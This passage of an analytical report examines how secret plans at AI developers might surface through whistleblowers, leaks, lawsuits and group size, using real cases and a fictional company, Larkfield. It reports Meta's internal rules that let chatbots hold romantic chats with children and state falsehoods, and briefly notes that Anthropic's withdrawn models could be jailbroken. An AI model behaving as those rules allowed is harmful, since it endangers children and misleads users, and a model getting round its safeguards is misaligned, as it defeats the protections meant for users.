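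The federal bill might not help the contractor either. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that the bill leaves out people who test a developer's models while working for someone else. The bill covers violations of federal law but not of state laws such as SB 53, so the contractor would have to show that Larkfield had failed to deal with a substantial danger.

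### Companies' own whistleblowing policies

Employees often try to raise a problem inside the company before going elsewhere. About three-quarters of recipients of SEC whistleblower awards had done so. It therefore matters who receives an internal report, whether that person can investigate senior managers, and what happens to the employee who made it.

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, began campaigning for developers to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. All six companies it examined claimed to have reporting channels and protection from retaliation, but five had not published their policies. OpenAI had, but only after the dispute over its exit agreements. None of the six published figures on how many reports it received or what happened to them. One insider who spoke to the organisers expected subtle consequences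 for using official channels, rather than dismissal.

That count predates SB 53's requirements. Large developers must now have an anonymous channel, and every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish a policy. The EU Code of Practice mentions publication as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk. Since going public, Anthropic has also had to follow a Nasdaq rule that requires it to publish a code of conduct that protects people who report misconduct. Such a code can be far less detailed than a full whistleblowing policy.

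### How far protection should extend

The case for broader protection is strongest for dangers that legislators have not anticipated, because the industry changes quickly and an employee may recognise a danger years before anyone passes a law against it. LawAI describes whistleblower laws as a way for governments to gather information with little burden on companies, which don't have to write new reports or wait for approval.

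Gitau and colleagues, who work for groups that campaign for stronger protection, support the federal bill but want several changes. They would remove the words about a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger, because an employer could cite almost any response, however superficial, as a defence. They also want the bill to protect outside evaluators and explicitly provide compensation for lost equity. Engineers at Anthropic report median total pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57% is equity, and courts have not settled whether a whistleblower can recover unvested shares. Employees on work visas have even more to lose, since dismissal could force them to leave the country.

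Companies also have reasonable objections to a very broad law. If it protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a developer could hire a rival's employee and obtain valuable research under the cover of whistleblowing. An employee who publicly described a dangerous capability might also help someone reproduce it. LawAI suggests protecting reports of serious danger only when they go to a secure government office. That would address most of these concerns if the office had the expertise to understand the reports and the power to act on them. LawAI notes that under SB 53 the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company is dangerous but has broken no law.

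Unfounded reports are also a problem, though a smaller one. The SEC complained in its 2025 report about frivolous claims for awards, and Debevoise notes that employees may not know about the competing considerations behind a decision. Requiring whistleblowers to reasonably believe what they report filters out some weak reports without punishing honest mistakes. Confidential investigations limit the harm to a company that has done nothing wrong.

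The hardest question is whether to protect employees who go to the press. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting them when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when there is an imminent and serious danger, with an exception for classified information. They acknowledge that protecting direct disclosure to the public would be unprecedented in US whistleblower law, though the proposal resembles the EU's rule. An employee could easily misjudge whether a danger is imminent and could not take the information back. But without some such protection, an employee whose report an agency ignores has a strong reason to leak documents anonymously.

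## Leaked documents

Leaks can reveal an internal plan within days, before any court or regulator has decided what outsiders may read. But most of the best-known leaks from AI developers revealed something the company was about to announce or had never denied. The leak that most clearly contradicted a public position came from Meta. A few famous cases can't show how often leaked documents contradict public statements, because selection bias affects which leaks make the news.

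### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta's internal rules for chatbot behaviour became public through Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025). The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, did not say who had supplied the document, but Meta confirmed that it was genuine.

The document ran to more than 200 pages and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's chatbots. Under these rules, a bot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could also make false claims about real people if it admitted that the claims were untrue. The limits included a ban on describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta also wrote that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the rules are evidence of what it was prepared to tolerate, which may differ from what it wanted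 its bots to do.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Horwitz that the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualised content about children and sexualised role play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had removed the passages after Horwitz asked about them, but it declined to release the revised document.

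If the passages conflicted with Meta's policies, as Stone said in the company's defence, then Meta had one position in those policies and another in the instructions it gave the people building its bots. It would be hard to blame a single employee, because Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Perhaps none of them read every example, which would make the contradiction careless rather than deliberate. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey called the episode evidence that the company "fundamentally has no regard for child safety", but the document doesn't establish that much about anyone's motives.

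Operating rules are still unusually valuable to investigators. Willison (2025) described documents like Meta's rules as some of the best available guides to how AI systems can be expected to behave. Meta's rules were also consistent with earlier reporting by the Wall Street Journal that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers.

### The files that Anthropic left open

The Anthropic leak of March 2026 was apparently accidental. The company stored website material in a publishing system that made every file public unless someone marked it private, and nobody had marked close to 3,000 unpublished files. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, explained that anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve them without logging in. Two outside security researchers examined the files, and Fortune told Anthropic about the exposure on 26 March.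 The company then closed off access and blamed "human error".

The most important file was a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. In it, Anthropic called Mythos its most powerful model so far and "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Anthropic planned to give a small group of organisations access first, so that they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools. The model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

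Before the leak, Anthropic had neither announced Mythos nor denied having such a model. Afterwards, it confirmed that it was testing one with early customers and called it "a step change". In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work, much as the leaked draft had described. The leak therefore gave outsiders a couple of weeks' notice of a release plan but did not expose a false statement.

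Drafts are risky evidence because a company may rewrite or abandon them. The leaked Anthropic draft had headings and a publication date, which suggested a real launch, and Anthropic confirmed this. But the draft also used the name Capybara, which Anthropic did not keep.

### Denise Dresser's memo

On 12 April 2026, OpenAI's new revenue chief, Denise Dresser, sent a memo that reporters were quoting by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) did not explain how the memo became public. The article attributed the memo to Dresser without qualification and reported no denial from OpenAI. Microsoft declined to comment, and Anthropic had no immediate comment.

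Dresser wrote that the partnership with Microsoft had been "foundational to our success" but had limited OpenAI's ability to reach business customers, many of whom used Amazon's cloud platform. She called demand through Amazon "frankly staggering". She also accused Anthropic of building its message on fear and, according to Fortune (2026), of inflating its revenue by about $8 billion a year.

OpenAI's move towards Amazon was already public. Amazon had recently announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI and a deal to distribute its platform for AI agents, and Microsoft had been describing OpenAI as a competitor since 2024. The memo added a senior executive's blunt account of why OpenAI was changing direction. Nothing in the reported extracts contradicts a definite public statement.

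Sales messages also tend to be enthusiastic, and Dresser was trying to motivate people to sell, so "staggering" shouldn't be read as a measurement. The $8 billion accusation is poor evidence of what OpenAI intended to do, because it concerns a competitor's accounts and was made when both companies were preparing to sell shares.

A memo that announces a decision is much stronger evidence, because whoever signs it has usually finished deciding. The Information's *Google Cloud and AWS Shine in Big Tech's Quarterly Update* briefly reported in the same month on a memo in which Meta confirmed plans to cut 10% of its staff.

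### Messages among staff

Informal messages are often the most quotable leaks but the least informative about plans. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, apologised in March 2026 for a memo in which he had called OpenAI's staff "gullible". Amodei has the authority to commit Anthropic to almost any plan, but the insult did not commit the company to one.

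In June 2026, the month the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, The New York Times reported on messages among the company's employees. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traced the crackdown to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said that Jassy had warned the Treasury Secretary that users could jailbreak the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards), and that Anthropic had known this could happen.

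Staff messages from that period could help test the official's claim by showing who knew about the weakness and when. They would be evidence of a company decision only if a manager had read them and approved the release anyway.

### How the leaks fare on the five tests

Staff messages have to be judged individually because so much depends on who wrote each one. The other three leaks can be compared directly.

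| Test for a real gap | Meta's chatbot rules | Anthropic's Mythos draft | Dresser's memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic document | Yes; Meta confirmed it | Yes; Anthropic confirmed it | Probably; OpenAI issued no reported denial |
| Author with authority | Yes; several departments approved it | Author unknown, but Anthropic confirmed the main points | Yes on sales; doubtful on wider strategy |
| Plan rather than proposal | Yes; staff were to follow the rules | Yes; customers were already testing the model | Partly; the Amazon partnership was under way, but much of the rest was persuasion |
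| Statement on the same matter | Yes; policies that prohibited the same conduct | No | No |
| Overlapping dates | Yes, on Meta's own account | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare |

The comparison of dates for Meta's passages and policies depends on Stone's wording. He described the policies only after Meta had removed the passages, so his statement alone can't show what the company was telling people earlier. But he said the passages "were and are" inconsistent with those policies, which implies that both were in force at the same time.

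### Checking that a leak is genuine

The simplest way to authenticate a leaked document is for the company to confirm it, as both Meta and Anthropic did. But a company may confirm that a document exists without confirming every passage, or may truthfully say that the document is out of date.

Without confirmation, an investigator must rely on where the document came from and whether its details check out. Files on a company's own server are better evidence than a screenshot because an outside expert can retrieve the originals. Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to do this with the Anthropic files. Roy Paz of LayerX Security had located the material separately, so the story didn't depend on one person's copy. Accurate details that only insiders could have known also help, although a forger with access to one real document can copy its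 style and names.

Publishers sometimes withhold the evidence readers need to verify a leak. Elon Musk has said that Tesla once caught a leaker by sending staff copies of an email that looked identical but had different spacing between sentences. A journalist who posts an exact copy may therefore expose the source. Paraphrasing protects the source better, but readers then have to trust the journalist.

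### Whether a company leaked on purpose

If executives leak a flattering document to a reporter, an investigator should treat it as another public statement, because the company chose what outsiders would see.

Carelessness is a likelier explanation for the Mythos leak than a publicity stunt, although the draft advertised an extraordinarily powerful model and Anthropic confirmed the most flattering part at once. The other leaked files included discarded banners and logos, details of a private retreat for European chief executives, and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Someone planning a stunt would have had little reason to expose these. Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code from its coding tool, Claude Code. Two such leaks in a week are bad publicity for a company that warns the public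 about cybersecurity.

Dresser's memo is harder to judge. Her line that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time" would suit an advertisement, but its complaint about Microsoft, a major investor, was awkward for the company. Any recipient could have forwarded the memo.

The fact that a leak helped a company is weak evidence that the company arranged it. Better evidence would be a message from its press office offering the document to a reporter, or server records showing that someone deliberately made the file public shortly before a reporter received a tip about it. A well-prepared reply from the company proves little, because reporters normally ask for comment before they publish.

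### What the law allows sources and publishers to do

An employee who gives a developer's confidential documents to a journalist usually has little legal protection. An employee who secretly records a meeting in California may also be committing a crime, even if they took part in the meeting, because the state generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded.

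Publishers have a much stronger position. The leading US case, *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), began when an unknown person illegally recorded a mobile phone call between two teachers' union officials in Pennsylvania during a dispute over pay. One of them talked about blowing off school board members' front porches. Frederick Vopper, a radio host, received the recording and broadcast it. The officials sued under wiretapping laws, which prohibit people from disclosing a call if they know or should know that it was intercepted illegally.

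The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the First Amendment protected the broadcast. Vopper had played no part in the interception and had obtained the tape lawfully, and the call concerned a matter of public importance. A reporter who receives a document about Larkfield's plans from an employee can make much the same argument, unless the reporter helped the employee break into an account or plant a microphone.

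The *Bartnicki* majority also declined to decide whether the same protection covers trade secrets or purely private information, a question that matters a great deal for AI developers. Breyer and O'Connor, two of the six justices in the majority, stressed in a concurrence that the ruling was narrow. They gave weight to the threat of violence on the tape, and few corporate planning documents contain anything comparable.

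In *Ford v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website from publishing Ford's internal documents, including material about future products, even though Ford had probably shown a violation of trade-secret law. An order against publication would have been a prior restraint, which courts almost never allow. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), by contrast, California's Supreme Court held that a judge could constitutionally bar a man from posting DVD-decryption software if it was a trade secret, because the technical details added little to public debate.

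These cases suggest that it would be safer for a journalist to report that Larkfield will stop selling its best model than to publish the code used to train it. The journalist may also be able to protect the source. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court stopped Apple from forcing news websites to reveal who had told them about an unreleased product, even though Apple argued that the details were trade secrets. Journalists have less certain protection in federal courts, because Congress has never passed a shield law like California's.

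The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive makes exceptions for freedom of expression, including freedom of the press, and for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

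Prosecutors allege that Alfozan hid the device, and The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported an allegation that he also planned to plant others. He faces one charge of intercepting, or attempting to intercept, oral communications. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which gave the maximum sentence as five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

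The Korea Times noted that the criminal complaint does not detail what Alfozan might have wanted to do with any recordings. Senior US officials have called the case an attempt to steal technology, and his lawyer denies any foreign involvement. In a motion for his release, the lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for the theory that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished. On 24 November, a magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). His trial is set for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

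The case has revealed nothing about OpenAI's plans. The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* reports that investigators could not at first read the device's encrypted data. If a secret recording from such a room reached a journalist, *Bartnicki* might protect the journalist, but it would not protect whoever made it.

### Harm to security and privacy

Leaks can hurt people who have nothing to do with the plan in question. The Anthropic files exposed information about an employee's family leave as well as a new model. They also described an upcoming event that Amodei and other chief executives would attend, which could have helped anyone who wanted to harass them.

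The Claude Code leak exposed source code, which competitors can study to learn how the product works and attackers can search for flaws, but from which outsiders can learn very little about what the company intends to do. Anthropic said the leak involved no sensitive customer data or credentials. A leak of model weights would be far worse, since anyone with enough computing power could run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

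Accidentally exposed documents are also becoming easier to exploit. Nolan points out that AI coding tools can scan large stores of public files and spot patterns a person might miss, so an unprotected draft is more likely to be noticed. Journalists and criminals have equal access to these tools.

Publishers can prevent some of this harm with little loss to the public. Fortune told Anthropic about the open files, which gave the company a chance to secure them, and Fortune could report the release plan without naming the employee on leave. Publishers can usually also leave out passwords, private details and technical methods, because readers don't need them to compare a plan with a public statement.

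Companies also respond to leaks by restricting what their staff can see and say. According to The AZB, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn publicly disputed the circumstances and raised concerns about whether employees would still feel able to discuss AI safety. Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) reported that OpenAI defended the dismissals by alleging a "significant breach of trust". Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right.

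## How long a secret plan could stay secret

Four things largely determine whether a secret plan comes out: how many people know about it, how long it has to stay secret, how much of it people write down, and whether carrying it out leaves traces outside the company. When a company restricts what its staff can see, fewer people can leak the plan.

### A formula for the chance of exposure

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), David Robert Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, used a formula that combined the number of people keeping a secret with the length of time they kept it. He wanted to show that a very large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would have been exposed long ago.

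The formula assumes that the people who know a secret generally try to keep it, that each has the same small chance of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. If N people know, p is each person's yearly chance of exposing the secret, and t is the number of years, then the chance L that it has come out is:

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

The term (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that nobody exposes the secret in a given year. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that somebody does. Grimes treats this chance as a constant yearly rate and uses an exponential to convert it into the chance of exposure within t years. The calculation omits the possibility that outsiders deduce the secret.

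Grimes estimated p from three American scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's (NSA) surveillance of internet users, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 | 30,000, the whole NSA staff | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, which Peter Buxtun exposed in 1972 | 6,700, the present-day officers of the US Public Health Service | 25 | 0.00000420 |
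| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI, which Frederic Whitehurst exposed in 1998 | 500, the FBI's modern forensic staff | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate for the main calculations, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, about 2,500 people could share a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure.

For 20 people, the lowest rate gives a yearly chance of a leak of 0.0000818, so L over two years is about 0.016%, or 1 in 6,100. For 5,000 people, the yearly chance is 0.0202, and L over five years is 9.6%. The FBI rate raises L to 1% for the smaller group and 97% for the larger one. A secret shared by 5,000 people for five years could therefore be fairly safe or almost certain to come out, depending on which scandal the rate is taken from.

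### Criticisms of the model

Grimes could only estimate p from secrets that came out, because nobody can list the ones that didn't. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that this may bias the sample. If nine equally large programmes stayed hidden for every one like PRISM that came out within six years, the chance of exposure over six years would be 10%, not 50%, and p would be about a seventh of the figure in the table. Grimes acknowledged the possible bias but thought the cautious headcounts more than made up for it.

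Those headcounts are very rough. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that 30,000 covers everyone at the NSA, including the janitors, while perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people were involved in PRISM. If 300 people knew about PRISM, p would be a hundred times higher, and a secret shared by 20 people would have a 1.6% chance of coming out in two years. If only 30 knew about PRISM, that chance would be about 15%.

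Hagen also disputes the length of the Tuskegee case. Grimes started counting in 1947, reasoning that the study became unethical only when doctors had penicillin and withheld it. But officials had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years would reduce the estimate of p from that case by more than a third.

The formula treats leaks as independent events, an assumption Grimes repeated in a 2021 paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. But leaks often come in clusters. One resignation can prompt several colleagues to talk in the same week, while an exit agreement that puts everyone's shares at risk can keep them all quiet. Robbins adds that a person's chance of talking may change over the years, since some secrets become less important to conceal.

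A single leak may not be enough to expose a secret plan. Hagen notes that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and that two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm before Snowden. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. In the Tuskegee case, a group of Black professionals sent an editorial denouncing the study to the New York Times and the Washington Post, and nothing happened. Grimes timed each case to the disclosure that finally succeeded, so p is closer to the rate at which secrets are exposed with proof than to the rate at which people talk, which is higher.

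Three cases would be very few even if the figures were sound, and the highest estimate of p is about 60 times the lowest. Chris Bauch, who handled the paper for the journal, replied to critics that three estimates were better than none. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, had also found that the chance of exposure wrongly fell as the people who knew the secret died, even though a secret stays exposed once it is out. Grimes fixed this in a *Correction* (2016). The error affected only shrinking groups, so the results for groups of constant size still stand.

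The formula for a constant group also has an odd limit, because the yearly rate can never exceed 1. By this formula, even a secret known to a million people would have a 37% chance of surviving the first year. The limit makes little difference for groups of the size involved in most company plans.

Hagen accepts that a larger group is more likely to be exposed, all else being equal, and Robbins considers that obvious. The formula fairly illustrates how the risk of exposure grows with group size and time, but it can't give a believable percentage for any particular secret.

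### Why AI companies may leak at a different rate

Secrets probably leak more readily from frontier developers than from the organisations Grimes studied. An NSA employee who reveals a classified programme can go to prison, while an AI researcher mainly risks losing their job and shares and being sued. AI researchers also move between rival companies, and many reporters want to talk to them. Axios' November 2026 story about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI drew on more than two dozen sources, whereas at Grimes's lowest rate, a secret shared by 5,000 people would leak about once every 50 years.

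Other differences may make AI plans easier to hide. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst all believed they had found serious wrongdoing. An engineer who thinks that keeping the best model in-house is lawful and prudent has much less reason to risk disclosing the plan.

An AI plan may also need to stay secret for only a short time. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, points out that many conspiracies succeed if they stay hidden until the people involved get what they want. If a company needs eight months to train a model and put it to work on its own research, a leak in the second year comes too late for anyone who wanted to object.

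### Deleted chats and unnecessary lawyers

A company that expects lawsuits can also reduce what a judge or a leaker will find. Google, a frontier AI developer, is the best-documented example, although the court findings concern its search, app store and advertising businesses.

Google's internal chat service deleted messages after 24 hours unless someone turned history on. ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts* reports that this practice began in 2008 and continued after Google received a notice to preserve evidence in the government's search case. In a brief, the Department of Justice complained that Google had kept deleting chats daily for nearly four years while under investigation, and had stopped only just before the department requested sanctions.

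Judge James Donato was the first to penalise Google for deleting chats, in a March 2023 ruling on its app store. According to Winston & Strawn's *Ephemeral Messaging and Permanent Consequences*, Google had not suspended deletion even for employees it had formally told to keep evidence. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* quotes Donato calling this an "intentional failure". The remedy was an instruction that let jurors infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case.

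Google also taught employees to "communicate with care" by avoiding terms such as "market share" and "dominance", as well as metaphors about war or sport. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* quotes guidance to address a message to a lawyer, mark it as privileged and ask the lawyer a question. Privilege protects genuine requests for legal advice, which many of these messages were not. Google's outside lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged, but had to hand them over after a review.

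Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, was "taken aback" by its efforts to avoid a paper trail, but he imposed no sanctions because the surviving evidence was enough to decide the case. Judge Leonie Brinkema likewise imposed no sanctions in the advertising case in April 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* quotes her as saying that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable", and Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts* called the outcome a slap on the wrist.

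These two rulings give companies an incentive to delete messages, because destroying the evidence could win them the case and may bring no extra penalty if they lose anyway.

Google defended its policy as ordinary housekeeping and compared casual chats to phone calls or in-person conversations, according to 404 Media. This defence is reasonable up to a point, since nobody expects a company to record every conversation, but it is weak once the company has a legal duty to preserve evidence.

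Mehta noted that the search case lacked the blatantly anticompetitive messages found in earlier antitrust cases, and concluded that Google had trained its employees "rather effectively" not to create bad evidence. A lack of incriminating documents is therefore only weak evidence that a company is honest. In the earlier example of leaked documents, a deceptive company had 200 documents that contradicted its public statements, while an honest one had 20. If the deceptive company avoided writing or deleted 90% of them, both companies would have 20, and the number that surfaced would no longer help to tell them apart.

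### Tighter secrecy at OpenAI

The most detailed reporting on secrecy inside an AI developer concerns OpenAI, and much of it comes from a July 2025 Financial Times story. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes "information tenting", under which employees could work only on projects they had clearance for. While OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss the model only with colleagues who also had access. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person who told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing", and adds that the company later refined the system.

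OpenAI had a plausible reason to tighten its internal security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the company feared corporate espionage and that the changes accelerated after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific breach (City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*).

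OpenAI also reportedly makes it riskier for employees to leak what they do know. In February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relayed The Information's account of how the company investigates leaks. When a news story about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, its security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. The system finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It's unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, but the tool may still deter employees who know about it.

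A company must keep its messages to search them for leakers, which limits how much it can delete. In *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, Palazzolo reports that, according to former employees, everyone at OpenAI, then a 3,000-person company, constantly discussed work on Slack. Lawyers could demand the same messages in a lawsuit, so it is difficult for a company to make leakers easier to trace while leaving less for a court to find.

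### Four plans at Larkfield

Suppose that in 2027 Larkfield, the fictional developer, is a private company in San Francisco, large enough that California's and New York's AI laws apply to it. It has four plans it would prefer to keep secret.

Larkfield has trained a model far stronger than anything it sells, and has decided to use it only for its own research. About 400 people work with it. At Grimes's lowest and highest leak rates, the chance of exposure over 18 months would be 0.2% and 13%, and even the higher figure looks too low for a company whose staff talk to reporters. Rumours could get out within weeks. Larkfield might also reveal the model by publishing a proof or a security discovery that no public model could have produced. California's officials should receive a summary of the risks from internal use within about three months, but the public can't request it.

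The decision never to sell the model would be harder to discover than the model itself. Outsiders who heard about the model would probably assume that Larkfield was still testing it, and a spokesperson could truthfully say so. Perhaps only a few executives would know about the decision. Suspicion would grow if rivals released equally strong models and Larkfield still didn't release its own, but that might take a year or more. An employee who told a reporter sooner would have almost no legal protection.

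The second plan involves only five executives. Over dinner, they agree that if a rival pulls ahead, Larkfield will abandon its published promise to stop training any model that fails certain safety tests. Nobody takes notes. Even at Grimes's highest rate, the chance that one of the five exposes the agreement in a given year is about 0.1%. If no rival pulls ahead, the executives never act on the agreement, and outsiders may never learn that the promise had become conditional.

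If a rival pulls ahead, the change will be hard to hide. Engineers would see training continue after a failed test, perhaps within days, and could report the breach to California's Attorney General with legal protection. If the executives rewrote the safety framework first, Larkfield would have to publish the new version within 30 days, and anyone who compared it with the old one could see that the promise was missing. But neither the engineers' report nor the new framework would reveal the dinner. Investigators would learn about it only if one of the five talked, or if lawyers questioned them under oath in a lawsuit, probably years later. If Larkfield's general counsel had been at the table, the company might also claim privilege. That dispute would take time to resolve, even though a lawyer's presence doesn't turn a business decision into legal advice.

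Larkfield also agrees privately with the US government on which customers may use its next model for the first three months. Perhaps 15 people at the company know, but so do officials at several agencies, and Larkfield can't control what those officials say. Customers who ask for access and don't get it will wonder why. Something similar happened in late June 2026, when The Information reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model over security concerns. The existence of an agreement like Larkfield's could therefore become public within days or weeks.

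The agreement's terms could stay secret for much longer. An agency might completely refuse a freedom-of-information request for them, as happened with the White House's testing framework. Challenging a refusal in court could take a year or more, and the challenge will probably fail if the agreement is properly classified.

Finally, Larkfield's founders plan to transfer control of the company from the nonprofit that appoints its board to a new investor. They can't complete this in secret. The state officials who supervise charities would normally examine the deal, and New York would require the company to list any new owner with 5% or more. Bankers, lawyers and the investor's staff would also know. The public would probably hear of the plan some months before the deal was completed, and soon afterwards at the latest.

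The early planning could stay hidden for years. Sam Altman's February 2022 proposal to remove OpenAI's nonprofit from formal control appeared in a court ruling almost four years later. In Google's advertising case, government lawyers quoted by Courthouse News wrote that Google employees outside the legal department had been studying since at least 2020 how the company could sell parts of its advertising business. In June 2025 the government was still trying to obtain some of those studies. Google (2025) argued that the judge's order covered less than the government claimed, and objected to handing over discussions that would reveal its lawyers' opinions or strategy. Google was studying what a court might force it to do, so the studies aren't evidence that it wanted to sell, but the case shows how long a company can keep such work private and how a privilege dispute can add to the delay.

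The times below are rough judgements, and they assume that nobody leaks the key documents early.

| Larkfield's plan | Channel most likely to reach it | How soon | What would block it | What might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a stronger model for internal use | Employees talking to reporters; confidential reports to California | Weeks or months for the model's existence; a year or more for the decision not to sell it | Restricted access; no legal protection for revealing a lawful plan; exemption from public-records law | Whether Larkfield ever meant to release it |
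| Abandon a safety commitment if a rival pulls ahead | Staff reports to the Attorney General; comparison of published frameworks | Days to about a month after Larkfield acts; possibly never if it doesn't | Five people and no notes; perhaps a claim of privilege | When the executives decided, and why |
| Agree with the government on who gets access | Officials or customers talking to reporters; freedom-of-information requests | Days or weeks for its existence; a year or more for its terms | Classification; commercial confidentiality | The full terms and the list of approved customers |
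| Transfer control to a new investor | State review and ownership filings; press reports from people close to the deal | Some months before completion, or soon afterwards | Confidentiality agreements; privilege | Earlier versions of the plan, unless a lawsuit reaches them |
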